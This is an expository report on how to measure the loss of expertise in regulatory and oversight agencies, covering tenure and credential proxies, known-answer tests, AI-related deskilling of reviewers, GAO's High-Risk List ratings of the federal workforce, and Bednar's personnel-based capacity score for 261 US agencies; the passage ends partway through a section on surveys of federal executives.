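# Measuring the loss of expertise in regulatory and oversight agencies

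## What expertise is and what can be counted

Regulatory and oversight agencies are public bodies whose staff check other people's work. A nuclear regulator's engineers read a company's calculations before the company may build a reactor. Patent examiners decide whether an invention is new, inspectors visit nursing homes, and auditors examine other government departments' programmes. The people under review often know more than the agency does about what is being checked, because they designed it or run it. The agency's staff need expertise, meaning enough knowledge and practised judgment to do the technical task themselves, or at least to tell whether someone else did it well.

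An agency loses expertise when people retire, resign or lose their jobs, and when those who stay stop practising. Nobody can count expertise directly, so researchers and auditors count proxies, which are things they expect to rise and fall with it, such as degrees, years of service or completed reviews. Much of the difficulty in measuring the loss arises because these proxies track expertise only loosely.

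### A reviewer and a safety analysis

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants. A company that wants to build a reactor might submit a calculation showing that the fuel would stay below a temperature limit if a certain pipe broke. An NRC engineer reviews the calculation without redoing all of it. The NRC describes this review as an audit of the applicant's analysis, and it lets the engineer expand or drop parts of the standard review plan if a manager approves and the engineer records the scope and depth of the review.

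The NRC's *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016), a short guide for reviewers of new reactors, describes what the engineer does when considering an independent check. The engineer first works out where the company's design parameters and assumptions come from, then judges how much margin lies between the result and the limit, how cautious the assumptions are, how much the component matters for safety, and whether the NRC has dealt with something similar before. If a check still seems necessary and the branch chief agrees, the engineer can take the design parameters from the application, feed them into a computer code, run a sample of the company's cases and compare the output with the company's. If the results differ widely, the engineer has to put a formal question to the company. The agency may base its conclusion only on what the company places on the record.

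Expertise lets an engineer notice, for example, that a company has used a heat-transfer formula at pressures where nobody has tested it. Judging ability is the narrower ability to tell whether an analysis made by someone or something else is sound. An engineer may have it without being able to produce the whole calculation alone. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) regard "verification competence", the skill of evaluating output, as measurable and liable to erode without practice.

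Capacity is the agency's ability to carry out a given task, in this case to review this application properly. It depends on expertise, staff numbers and organisation. An agency with an excellent engineer may still lack capacity if that engineer has nine other applications to review. Conversely, capacity can outlast a loss of expertise in the licensing office, because the job aid allows the office to turn to the NRC's research staff or to contractors when it lacks the resources or experience for an analysis. Performance is what the agency delivers, in this case the reviews its staff finish and the faults they find.

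Williams (2020), in *Beyond State Capacity*, distinguishes a bureaucracy's performance, which is what it did, from its capacity, which is what it could do. Capacity covers policies and circumstances that may not exist yet, so any figure for it is partly speculation. Williams also warns against adding up individual skills to get an organisation's ability. Where every member of a team has to get a part right, skills multiply. Suppose four specialists each handle one part of a safety review and each gets it right nine times in ten. The whole review will be right about 66 times in 100. If a newcomer who is right half the time takes over one part, that figure drops to 36, although the average skill on the team has fallen only from 90 to 80 per cent. Ability also depends on how people are organised. Williams gives the example of the failed launch of healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance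 website. The government had plenty of people with the right technical skills and could have hired more, but it allocated them badly and nobody was clearly in charge.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses one term, "skills gap", across these distinctions. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2023) defines it as a "staffing gap" (too few people to do the work), a "competency gap" (people without the skills, abilities or behaviours to do it successfully), or both. Staffing gaps are fairly easy to count, but competency gaps are harder. GAO reported in 2015 that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps federal staff records and sets personnel policy, had no government-wide data on competency gaps because agencies varied in how well they could assess their own staff.

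### Five kinds of measure

Scholars disagree about what to count. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, sorts measures of government quality into procedures, capacity (resources and professionalisation), outputs and autonomy, and rejects the output measures. Williams wants more attention to performance because people can at least observe it, but concedes that a poor outcome may only mean that the government had other priorities. There are five kinds of usable measure for the narrower question of whether an agency is losing expertise.

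- Credentials and tenure come from staff records. Tenure is how long an employee has served, in the agency or in government as a whole. Such records can cover an entire workforce year after year and show its make-up changing, but a degree or a long career does not establish that its holder can do the task today.
- Attrition is the share of a workforce that departs over a period, and vacancies are posts with nobody in them. Both show the pace of loss soon after it happens. They do not show what the leavers knew, or whether they passed any of it on.
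- In-house share is the part of an agency's technical analysis that its own staff do, as opposed to contractors, regulated firms or software. A falling share suggests that staff are getting less practice. It leaves open whether they can still judge the analysis that others now do for them.
- The quality of finished work covers audits of past reviews, errors that surface later and faults that come back after an agency has recorded them as fixed. This is closest to what the public cares about. But a good result may owe more to a contractor or a careful applicant than to the agency's reviewers, and a bad one may come from haste.
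- Direct tests of skill put staff in front of a task and score the result. One version measures unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task without the software normally used. Another is the known-answer test, in which reviewers get cases whose faults the tester already knows. Tests come nearest to measuring expertise itself, though only for the tasks and the people in them.

### What years of service leave out

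Tenure is among the easiest of these to obtain, but it can mislead. In a hypothetical agency of 100 specialists, 20 have 30 years' service, 60 have 10 years and 20 have one year, so mean tenure is 12.2 years. The table shows three different losses at this agency.

| | Staff | Mean tenure (years) | Median tenure (years) | Staff with 30 years | Staff with a year or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 12.2 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
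| Ten of the most senior leave and ten newcomers replace them | 100 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| The agency dismisses the 20 newest | 80 | 15.0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Both groups go and nobody replaces them | 70 | 12.9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

When the senior people leave, headcount does not change, and the three-year drop in mean tenure barely reflects the loss of half of the most experienced group. When the agency dismisses its newest staff, mean tenure rises to 15.0, which suggests a more experienced workforce even though the agency has lost the people who would have taken over in twenty years. When both losses occur, the agency has 30 fewer people and a slightly higher mean tenure than before. The median stays at 10 throughout. Attrition rates make the dismissals look like the larger loss, at 20 per cent of staff against 10 per cent for the senior departures, but the dismissals remove only 20 years of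 accumulated service and the senior departures remove 300. Tracking the loss requires the whole distribution of service, ideally broken down by specialism, because losing ten people from a single field is very different from losing one from each of ten fields.

Even an exact record of tenure may be a poor guide to skill. In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat (2012) followed nearly 10,000 US patent applications from January 2001. Examiners in their first year or so added about 6.5 references to earlier patents, while those with eight or more years' service added 1.7 fewer, which suggests a less thorough search. The experienced examiners also granted applications 11 percentage points more often. Easier cases probably don't explain the difference, because most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number. Lemley and Sampat could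 not say which group was right, but they compared the results with decisions at the European Patent Office. Both groups were about equally likely to grant applications that the European office had granted, but experienced examiners were more likely than new ones to grant those it had rejected.

Workload explains a good deal of the apparent decline in examiners' rigour with age. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used 1.4 million applications to track individual examiners through their promotions. Each promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for a case. For applications in artificial intelligence, the allowance is 45.1 hours at the junior pay grade GS-7 and 23.4 hours at GS-14. As the time roughly halved, grant rates rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points, with years of experience held constant.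 Some of their estimates suggest that experience by itself makes examiners less inclined to grant. Because longer-serving examiners in that office also had less time per case and, at the top grades, less supervision, comparing them with new examiners does not measure skill alone.

Credentials have a similar problem, at least among researchers who review papers for scientific journals. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, a report on a randomised trial, cites earlier findings that academic rank, research training and grant funding do not predict who reviews well. Attrition data rarely include information on how good the leavers were. In Lemley and Sampat's sample, about a fifth of all examiners, and 27 per cent of those who joined in 2001, had left by the end of 2006. Lemley and Sampat had only one rough sign of diligence, the number of references each examiner added,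 and future leavers did not differ significantly from stayers on that measure.

### Testing reviewers directly

A known-answer test avoids these inferences. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on scientific publishing, recounts a well-known case in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 people who review for the medical journal *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers caught between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine. No one could have worked out that figure from the reviewers' careers or the number of reviews they had completed. Margondai and colleagues propose planting known errors in AI output and recording how many the staff who check it detect. To test the nuclear engineer, a colleague could alter one assumption in an old safety analysis and see whether the engineer notices.

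Tests with planted errors cover only the errors the tester thought of, and a handful of cases per person gives a noisy score. A single round also cannot measure loss. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, argues that skill decay is the most visible harm AI can do to learners, because earlier assessments show that they once had the skill. An agency that has never tested its reviewers has no earlier scores to compare with new ones.

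### Leading and lagging indicators

Some measures are also leading indicators, which change before oversight fails, while others are lagging indicators, which change only afterward. If the nuclear engineer's senior colleagues retire, or if contractors take over the confirmatory calculations, staff and contract records change immediately, perhaps years before a review misses a fault. If somebody finds a fault in the finished plant that the review should have caught, the evidence is much stronger, but by then the plant has already been built. Frakes and Wasserman judged the quality of the extra patents partly by whether their owners later renewed them and whether other patents cited them, which takes years to find out.

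Leading indicators are mostly proxies, so they give false alarms. For example, people retire every year from agencies that continue to work well. Direct tests of skill are unusual because they detect a loss that has already happened, but can do so before it causes the agency to miss a problem.

### When software does part of the work

When people did the reviewing themselves, performance was reasonable evidence of expertise. If the engineers who understood reactor physics left, reviews would probably get slower or worse, and applicants or inspectors might notice. Software that drafts a review, repeats a calculation or flags likely errors makes performance weaker evidence of expertise. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) distinguish what individuals can do, what an organisation can do, and what people and AI achieve together. They argue that joint output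 can improve while people lose the abilities needed to supervise or replace the software.

Suppose, for illustration, that a batch of applications contains 100 faults, and an agency's reviewers, working alone, find 70. The agency then buys software that finds 80. The reviewers, whose skills have not yet declined, find 70 per cent of the remaining 20, which brings the total to 94. After some years with less practice, they could find only 40 of the 100 on their own. They now catch 8 of the 20 that the software misses, and the total is 88. This is still an improvement on the original 70, but for the kinds of fault that the software never catches, detection has fallen from 70 per cent to 40. (This assumes that reviewers find the software's misses as easily as other faults; if both tend to overlook the same things, detection is lower still.) Outside a test, nobody would know that the batch contained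 100 faults, because the agency has a record only of those that somebody found.

Some evidence shows that assisted and unaided results can diverge in this way. Riva and colleagues describe a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted access to an AI tutor raised practice grades by 48 per cent. Once the tutor was removed, these students' exam results were 17 per cent below those of students who had never had it. In another experiment, with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved the drafting of junior lawyers more than that of seniors. Three months later, in a task without AI, the advantage was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no average gain. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) examines a case closer to the work of a safety reviewer, a tool that plans radiation treatment for cancer patients. The tool performed well, but the clinicians'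 skill declined in manual planning and also in quality-checking, which is a form of judging ability. One physicist reported sometimes doubting their own view even when they disagreed with the AI, though such remarks are self-reports rather than test scores.

New recruits may be the hardest group to monitor. Riva and colleagues distinguish deskilling, the decay of a competence someone already had, from "never-skilling", the failure to acquire it during training. A recruit who has always worked with the software has no earlier unaided score to compare with later ones.

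Other evidence suggests that people can use such tools without losing skill. Riva and colleagues note that customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant kept part of their productivity gain when the system went down, and that a version of the high-school tutor that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided harming students' learning. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Most research on AI follows individuals for minutes or weeks, and Riva and colleagues acknowledge that they infer effects on organisations from it.

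The idea that AI will conceal a loss of expertise inside an oversight agency is a hypothesis. It is right only if staff become less skilled at working unaided while they use the software, and the figures managers ordinarily watch, such as output and speed, hold steady or improve. An accounting firm did lose a skill this way without noticing. The NRC's faster reviews fit the hypothesis, but they also fit a simple gain in efficiency. The hypothesis would be weaker if reviewers at some agency had used such software for several years and still found planted errors at their old rate with it switched off.

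## GAO's high-risk rating of the federal workforce since 2001

GAO keeps a High-Risk List of federal programmes and functions that it considers seriously vulnerable to fraud, waste, abuse or mismanagement, or in need of transformation. The list dates from 1990, and GAO updates it about every two years, around the start of each new Congress. Management of the federal workforce has been on the list since 2001, under the name "strategic human capital management". GAO now concentrates on skills gaps and rates progress against five published criteria. Because the ratings measure how well the government manages those gaps, an agency's expertise can change a good deal without affecting them.

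### From personnel policy to skills gaps

GAO's first high-risk list had 14 areas and the latest, from February 2025, has 38. According to the *High-Risk Series* (2025), GAO considers whether a problem involves matters such as public health, safety or national security, and whether it could lead to failed programmes, injuries or deaths. At least $1 billion must also be at risk, for example in improper payments or lost revenue. GAO had removed 29 areas by 2025, some within four or five years, but the Defense Department's supply chain took 29 years to come off the list.

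GAO's original complaint about the workforce was broad. According to its *High-Risk Series* (2003), the basic problem was that the government had long lacked a consistent strategy for assembling, managing and maintaining the staff it needed. GAO stressed that federal employees were not the problem, and blamed policies and practices that many people saw as outdated and over-regulated. Since February 2011 GAO has focused on skills gaps because, according to its *Strategic Management of Human Capital*, they can make government costlier and less efficient. This focus is closer to expertise, but GAO still judges the area by criteria that it issued in November 2000 for the whole high-risk list, which also covers areas such as flood insurance and weapons purchases.

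### The five criteria

The 2017 edition of GAO's *High-Risk Series* gives the criteria in full:

- Leadership commitment means that top leaders show strong commitment and support.
- Capacity means that the agency has the people and resources to resolve the risk.
- An action plan has to define the root cause and the solutions, and provide for substantially completing the corrective measures.
- Monitoring requires a programme that checks, with independent validation, that the measures work and will last.
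- Demonstrated progress means that the agency can show progress in carrying out the measures and in resolving the problem.

Since 2015 GAO has rated each criterion "met" when no significant action remains, "partially met" when the agency has taken some but not all of the necessary actions, and "not met" when it has taken few or none. An area normally has to meet all five criteria to leave the list.

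When GAO rates the capacity of the workforce area, it assesses whether OPM and other agencies have the means to close skills gaps, not whether an agency can review a drug factory or a reactor design. In April 2023, for example, GAO noted that personnel offices lacked some of the skills they needed for workforce planning, a problem that even an agency with excellent inspectors could have.

### Ratings from 2017 to 2025

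In February 2025 GAO rated leadership commitment as met and demonstrated progress as not met. It rated capacity, action plan and monitoring as partially met. All five ratings were the same as in 2023, and four had not changed since 2017.

| Edition | Leadership commitment | Capacity, action plan and monitoring | Demonstrated progress | Areas on the list | Other areas with skills gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
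| 2017 | Met (raised) | Partially met | Not met | 34 | 15 |
| 2019 | Met | Partially met | Not met | 35 | 16 |
| 2021 | Partially met (lowered) | Partially met | Not met | 36 | 22 |
| 2023 | Met (raised) | Partially met | Not met | 37 | 22 |
| 2025 | Met | Partially met | Not met | 38 | 20 |

The leadership rating has changed three times, each time because of events at OPM and not because federal staff had become more or less skilled. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* attributes the rise in 2017 to regulations OPM published in December 2016, which required agencies to address and monitor skills gaps. In March 2021 GAO lowered the rating because acting directors had led OPM for 18 of the previous 24 months. OPM had also cancelled its 2020 round of annual meetings, at which agencies report their progress on skills gaps, citing the pandemic. GAO restored the rating in 2023, after the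 Senate had confirmed a director and OPM had resumed running the council of agencies' personnel chiefs.

The evidence behind the other ratings is similar. On demonstrated progress, GAO credited OPM in 2025 with helping agencies fill 75 per cent of the urgent posts they had identified under the 2021 infrastructure law, but noted that OPM had missed a goal on using workplace flexibilities to recruit and keep staff. In 2021 GAO reported that OPM had made available 43 of the 48 "tools and flexibilities" it was preparing to help agencies reduce skills gaps. That figure measures OPM's activity, but an agency might have all 48 and still be short of people who can do the work.

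The three-level scale also does not show changes in how OPM monitors the problem. According to GAO's 2019 *High-Risk Series*, OPM was sending agencies a quarterly dashboard of 12 metrics on their progress. By 2021 it had developed four common metrics for identifying current and emerging gaps, as GAO had recommended in 2015. In 2024 it described the risks posed by its own gaps. GAO rated monitoring as partially met throughout.

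GAO also counts the other high-risk areas in which skills gaps play a part. That count rose from 15 in 2017 to 22 in 2021, then fell to 20 in 2025. The recent fall probably means little, because five areas dropped out and three were added. One addition was food safety, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not worked out how many investigators it needed to meet its targets for foreign inspections. One area that dropped out was the protection of technologies critical to national security, although GAO wrote in the same edition that agencies in that area still needed to improve their workforce planning.

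### Oversight agencies on the list

Several of GAO's examples concern staff who check other people's work. In 2025, GAO found significant vacancies among the FDA investigators who inspect drug factories and among those who inspect the organisations that run clinical trials. FDA officials said that investigators had the highest attrition in the agency. The FDA had stopped all but the most critical inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. It returned to normal operations in the United States in July 2021 and began to do so abroad in March 2022, but the shortage of investigators made it harder to return to its earlier rate of inspection.

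The FDA also shows that an agency can improve its management of a skills gap without closing it. GAO recommended in January 2022 that the FDA write an agency-wide workforce plan, Congress required one by law that December, and the FDA issued it in January 2024. A year later, the agency still had significant vacancies among its investigators. Vacancies and inspection counts help show how much inspecting the FDA can do, but they do not measure how many faults an investigator would notice in a factory.

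The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needs toxicologists, biologists and economists to assess the risks of new and existing chemicals. In 2023 GAO said that the EPA had not yet set recruitment targets for the technical posts it needed to fill to clear a backlog of chemical reviews. Two years later, poor planning was still making it harder for the agency to recruit, develop and retain these specialists. GAO's entry does not include the number of toxicologists who had left or any assessment of the quality of their reviews. A shrinking backlog would not prove that the EPA had enough expertise, because reviewers can also clear cases faster by examining them less closely.

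The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is short of revenue agents, revenue officers and special agents, who enforce tax law and identify and collect unpaid tax. GAO wants the IRS to develop a strategy for hiring and training them. In 2021 GAO labelled the problem "workforce planning, staffing, and skills". In 2023 it dropped "skills" from the label but described the problem in almost exactly the same way, and in 2025 it restored the word. These changes to the label are not evidence that the employees' abilities changed.

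Only five of the 20 examples of skills gaps in the 2025 edition have "skills" in their label. The other 15 come under staffing, training or workforce planning. This fits GAO's definition of a skills gap, which includes having too few people, but it means the count of affected areas is mostly a count of agencies with vacancies or inadequate plans.

The Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management, which oversees the cleanup of nuclear weapons sites, is one of the few cases with figures. It had 263 vacancies at the end of fiscal year 2023, and 44 per cent of its staff will be eligible to retire by 2030, which is a leading indicator of further loss. The office is short of nuclear safety specialists and of the representatives who monitor safety at the sites. GAO says that staff shortages there have already caused project failures, delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents. The accidents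 are a lagging indicator, since they happen after expertise has been lost.

GAO's advice to the Department of Transportation comes closest to addressing whether an agency can evaluate what others submit to it. The department oversees the safety of automated technologies. GAO recommended that it assess skill gaps among the engineers, data analysts, attorneys and cybersecurity staff involved, partly so that it would understand what expertise it already had. The recommendation was still open in January 2025. Until the department assesses these skills, it will have no baseline for measuring a later loss of expertise.

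### OPM's gaps in its own workforce

OPM is supposed to help other agencies close their skills gaps, but it has several of its own. In March 2022, an outside assessment sponsored by OPM found gaps in project management, organisational performance, leadership development and data analysis. It concluded that these gaps might limit OPM's ability to help other agencies. OPM tells other agencies to use their human capital operating plans to describe their skills gaps and their strategies for closing them. GAO found in 2023 that OPM's own plan did not explicitly describe strategies for closing its gaps.

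In February 2023 GAO made two recommendations to OPM, and OPM agreed with both. The first was to document and monitor the risks that the gaps posed to OPM's objectives, and OPM had done this by June 2024. The second was to write an action plan that listed OPM's most important occupations, identified which of them had gaps, and explained how OPM would measure progress. In March 2025 OPM told GAO that the change of administration had affected this work and that it was reassessing how to proceed.

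GAO (2026) found in July that OPM's headcount had fallen by 1,052, or 35 per cent, between December 2024 and March 2026. Of those who left, 57 per cent had at least 11 years' service and 18 per cent had at least 31. OPM also lost 41 per cent of its staff under 30 over the same period. Its workforce policy office shrank by 45 per cent between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, and its accountability and compliance office by 41 per cent.

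GAO says only that the cuts risk worsening OPM's skills gaps, and these figures do not prove that the gaps have widened. OPM had no action plan identifying the occupations with gaps when the cuts began, and it still has not produced one. Officials said they were giving priority to workforce changes that fit the agency's new strategic plan. OPM has also proposed using AI tools and newer computer systems in offices with fewer staff, for instance to improve financial reporting.

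### How well the rating detects a loss

If the EPA lost a third of its toxicologists in a year, it might put a senior official in charge of the problem, write a recruitment plan and report on it every quarter. The agency would then have a good case for higher ratings on leadership, action plan and monitoring, even though it had far less expertise. The loss might lower the capacity rating in the separate entry for EPA chemical reviews, which GAO rated as partially meeting all five criteria in 2025. The loss would be much less likely to affect the workforce area, where GAO gives a single set of ratings for the whole government.

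The scale also limits how much decline the ratings can show. The rating for demonstrated progress has been at the lowest level since at least 2017, so it cannot fall further. "Partially met" covers everything between a few useful steps and nearly all of the necessary ones, so conditions can worsen without changing the rating. GAO lowered ratings for three other areas in 2025, but it has lowered a rating in the workforce area only once since 2017, over the leadership of OPM.

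Timing is a more serious weakness for anyone who wants an early warning. The February 2025 ratings cover actions only up to the end of the previous Congress, just before the new administration took office. They therefore exclude the departures that followed. GAO later found that 18 of 22 large agencies shrank by more than 10 per cent in 2025. GAO expects to publish its next update in 2027, so the ratings will have stood for about two years despite rapid changes in the workforce. GAO can add an area to the list between updates, as it did with security clearances in 2018, but it cannot signal a decline in the workforce this way because that area has been listed since 2001.

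The rating also depends on information that agencies choose to collect. Government Executive (2015) reported GAO's finding that agencies often tracked metrics that could not be used to assess progress on skills gaps accurately. Auditors were then one of six groups of jobs that OPM regarded as critical across government. By October 2022 OPM no longer counted them as a government-wide skills gap, partly because it had itself recommended removing them in light of the progress made. That may have been the right decision, but GAO's account of it does not mention any test of whether auditors had become better at finding faults.

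There is still a good case for the High-Risk List. GAO has kept the workforce on it through five presidencies and has used the same public criteria since 2000, so readers can compare editions and see the reasons for each rating. The list also gets Congress's attention. At a hearing on the 2025 edition, Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, warned that the government lacked the skills for important work, including work central to public safety, according to Federal News Network's *‘How you do it matters’* (2025).

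GAO's recommendations are probably more useful for detecting a loss of expertise than its ratings, because each one names an agency and a task whose completion can be checked. Between early 2023 and January 2025, the number of open recommendations on human capital fell from 138 to 60, but the number for OPM rose from 28 to 33, over half of the remaining total. OPM's record was already poor. In 2018 it had implemented about 38 per cent of the recommendations GAO had made four years earlier, compared with 77 per cent across government, according to Government Executive (2019).

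A falling number of open recommendations does not measure expertise, since an agency can complete a plan and still lack the people. The savings that GAO attributes to progress in this area do not measure it either. Of the roughly $920 million saved since 2001, more than $915 million came from the Army replacing military personnel with cheaper civilians. The recommendations help most when GAO asks an agency to find out what its staff can do, as it did with the Department of Transportation.

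GAO has issued no new ratings since February 2025, but it has returned to the subject. In August 2025, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) listed critical skills gaps among the matters on which GAO most wanted OPM to act. That December, *Government Performance* (2025), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, again described skills gaps as prevalent across many parts of the government. GAO has said that its future updates will reflect policy changes made after the 2025 cut-off, but it may have trouble finding out about them. For the July 2026 report on OPM's workforce, GAO asked for documents on the agency's reorganisation and workforce planning. OPM commented on a draft, but it supplied none of the documents, refused to meet GAO and did not answer its written questions. GAO therefore could not give a complete account of what OPM had changed or how the changes had affected OPM's ability to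 do its job.

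## A capacity score for 261 US agencies built from personnel records

In 2019 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal public land, announced that it would move its headquarters from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado. Much of the staff retired or found other jobs instead of moving. The headquarters lost 34 per cent of its employees with more than 25 years' service, and employees told reporters that the loss made it hard to evaluate proposed regulations and laws. GAO's ratings of the federal workforce are too general to show a loss like this in one bureau, but staff records might. In *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021*, the legal scholar Nicholas Bednar (2023) opens with the bureau's move, then uses such records to build a yearly capacity score for 261 agencies.

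### Choosing whom to count

OPM keeps records on federal civilian employees in its Enterprise Human Resources Integration database and publishes a version of it as FedScope. Each record gives the employee's agency, occupation, education, salary, length of service, location and supervisory status. The data cover more than 750 agencies and offices but leave out the Federal Reserve, the Postal Service, most intelligence agencies and the White House Office. Bednar collected over 190 million records for 1998 to 2021, covering far fewer people because the same person appears again every year.

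Bednar focused on one task, policymaking, and especially on writing regulations, because agencies do this under similar procedures and so can be compared. According to the online appendix, Bednar identified the staff who do this work by reading eight editions of an OPM handbook that describes every federal occupation. An occupation counted as policymaking if any edition mentioned work such as developing regulations, planning policies or advising on programmes. This includes tax law specialists, who prepare regulations and rulings, but not tax examiners, who process returns. Bednar also included scientific and technical occupations, such as nuclear engineers and toxicologists, because lawyers may draft a technical rule but rely on specialists for its substance.

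The resulting list is very broad. It includes chaplains, podiatrists and hospital housekeeping managers, as well as many people whose main work is checking others, such as auditors, mine safety inspectors and aviation safety staff. Bednar argues that capacity means what an agency could do, so a physician at the Department of Veterans Affairs belongs on the list even if nobody has yet asked them to help with a regulation. When Bednar removed the research occupations, the new scores correlated at 0.80 with the originals (1 would be perfect agreement).

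Bednar then dropped the smallest agencies and many minor military offices, which left 5,590 scores, one for each agency in each year with data. Most cabinet departments have a score for the whole department and separate scores for their bureaus. The Environmental Protection Agency has only an agency-wide score, because OPM's data do not divide it into smaller units. If its chemical reviewers left, their loss would be hidden in an average that includes all of the agency's other scientists and lawyers.

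### Five indicators and one score

For each agency and year, Bednar calculated five indicators. The last column of the table comes from the statistical model described below it.

| Indicator | What it stands for | Average | Standard deviation | Slope in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policymaking staff with a college education | Technical knowledge | 74% | 17 points | 0.23 |
| Mean salary of policymaking staff (2020 dollars) | Ability to recruit and keep people | $115,850 | $21,560 | 0.23 |
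| Share of the agency's staff in policymaking jobs | Organisation around policymaking | 50% | 24 points | 0.23 |
| Mean length of service of policymaking staff | Experience | 15.6 years | 3.3 years | 0.007 |
| Number of policymaking staff (logarithm) | Amount of work possible at once | 6.28 | 2.31 | 0.004 |

The third indicator is the most indirect because personnel records don't show how well people work together. Bednar assumed that an agency with a large share of its staff in policymaking jobs has probably organised itself to make policy well. Because the last row uses a logarithm, growing from 100 to 200 people counts as much as growing from 1,000 to 2,000.

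Bednar combined the five indicators using a latent-variable model, which uses several observable measures to estimate something that can't be observed directly. School testing uses the same method. Pupils who get one difficult question right tend to get others right too, and the model estimates the abilities that best explain the whole pattern of answers. Questions that separate strong pupils from weak ones get more weight. In Bednar's version, each agency in a given year replaces a pupil, and the five indicators replace the questions.

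Bednar first converted each indicator into standard deviations above or below its average. The model then gives the expected value of indicator *j* for agency-year *i* as

γⱼ(αⱼ + βⱼxᵢ)

where xᵢ is the unknown capacity, αⱼ sets the level of the indicator when capacity is zero, and βⱼ and γⱼ together determine how steeply the indicator rises with capacity. Actual values scatter around the expected ones. The model is Bayesian, which means that it starts from very loose assumptions about all the unknown quantities and uses the data to narrow them down. In practice a computer draws thousands of combinations of values that would plausibly have produced the data. The final scores run from −2.38 to 3.59, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.68.

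An advantage of this method is that the weights come from patterns in the data, not from the researcher's opinion of what matters. But the weights are lopsided. Each slope in the table is the product of the β and γ that Bednar reports for that indicator. The slopes for education, pay and the share of policymaking staff are nearly equal, and each is about 30 times as steep as the slope for length of service. An agency's score therefore depends almost entirely on those three indicators and hardly at all on length of service.

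Bednar describes all five coefficients as substantively meaningful, but checks in the appendix suggest that two of them make little difference. The scores barely change when the number of staff is left out, or when average service is replaced with the total years that all policymaking staff have accumulated, although average and total service can behave quite differently when an agency hires a lot of people. The model gives more weight to indicators that rise and fall together across agencies, and long service apparently does not go with degrees and high pay. Bednar also ruled out negative slopes, reasoning that policymakers go on building expertise throughout their careers, so a relationship that is really negative could appear as a slope this close to zero.

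Pay caused a different problem, because a salary is competitive only relative to what someone could earn elsewhere. Bednar tried replacing salary with the gap between federal and outside pay. The scores for the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Health and Human Services rose, even though Veterans Affairs had blamed its recruiting trouble on uncompetitive salaries. This probably happened because the outside data put many doctors in a general category with lower-paid health workers, which made it look as if the doctors would lose money by leaving. Bednar went back to plain salaries.

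### Checking the scores

Bednar expected technical agencies to score high, agencies with a record of mismanagement to score low, and regulators to score higher than agencies that mainly enforce the law or pay benefits. The scores of 34 departments and large independent agencies fit these expectations. Eight of the top ten were mainly regulators, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Trade Commission. The Department of Homeland Security came last. Ranking them by number of policymaking staff gives almost the opposite order, with Veterans Affairs at the top.

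This is a fairly weak test, because a formula that gives higher scores for degrees, high pay and a large share of policy staff will put agencies full of lawyers and engineers near the top whether or not those people are good at their jobs. Homeland Security scores low partly because it employs so many officers at borders and airports, and Bednar says a low score does not mean an agency is bad at its main work. An agency can also score relatively well while struggling with its workload, as the office that runs the immigration courts does. It had a backlog of more than 3.7 million cases in February 2025.

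Bednar also compared the scores with OPM's annual survey of federal employees. Employees at agencies with higher scores were more likely to agree that their workforce had the knowledge and skills it needed, but the correlation was only 0.32. The correlation was 0.49 for the statement that their unit could recruit people with the right skills. Some weakness is expected because the survey covers everyone in an agency and the score covers only policymaking staff. But Bednar tried 16 versions of the score and chose the one that agreed best with this survey, so the correlations, if anything, overstate how well the two measures agree.

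The most demanding check compared agencies' scores with how quickly they finished regulations. Bednar took 1,705 significant regulations that agencies proposed during the first terms of Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump, and measured the days from the published proposal to the agency's final submission to the White House office that reviews regulations. The average was 488 days. Among comparable rules still unfinished the same number of days after proposal, a rule from an agency one standard deviation above the average score was 12 per cent more likely to be finished at that point than a rule from an average agency. A rule from an agency one standard deviation below the average was 10 per cent less likely. These estimates control for the agency's workload, independence and political leaning. When Bednar added less important rules, for a total of 5,375, the effect pointed the same way but was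 no longer statistically significant.

In a longer follow-up article, *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, Bednar (2025) studied 5,161 rules from 152 agencies and found that agencies with low scores were less likely to complete their rules, even where the president had considerable control over them. This is reasonable evidence that the score is related to whether agencies finish their regulations.

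It is much weaker evidence of judging ability. An agency may finish a rule quickly because its economists are quick to spot a bad cost estimate, or because nobody checked the estimate. Timing also starts only when the agency publishes its proposal, after its staff have done much of the analysis. By Bednar's figures, agencies in Trump's first term would rank above their predecessors on speed. They completed 68 per cent of the rules they began, compared with about 62 per cent under Bush and Obama, and took less time on average. But Bednar notes that the Trump administration had a low success rate when its policies reached the federal courts, although courts strike down rules for many reasons, some of which have little to do with technical skill.

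### Asking federal executives

Researchers can also ask people who deal with an agency how skilled its staff are. *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill* (Richardson, Clinton and Lewis, 2018) uses a 2014 survey of political appointees and senior career managers, to which 3,551 of 14,698 people responded. The survey asked a random subsample, "How skilled are the workforces of the following agencies?", with answers from 1 (not at all skilled) to 5 (very skilled).

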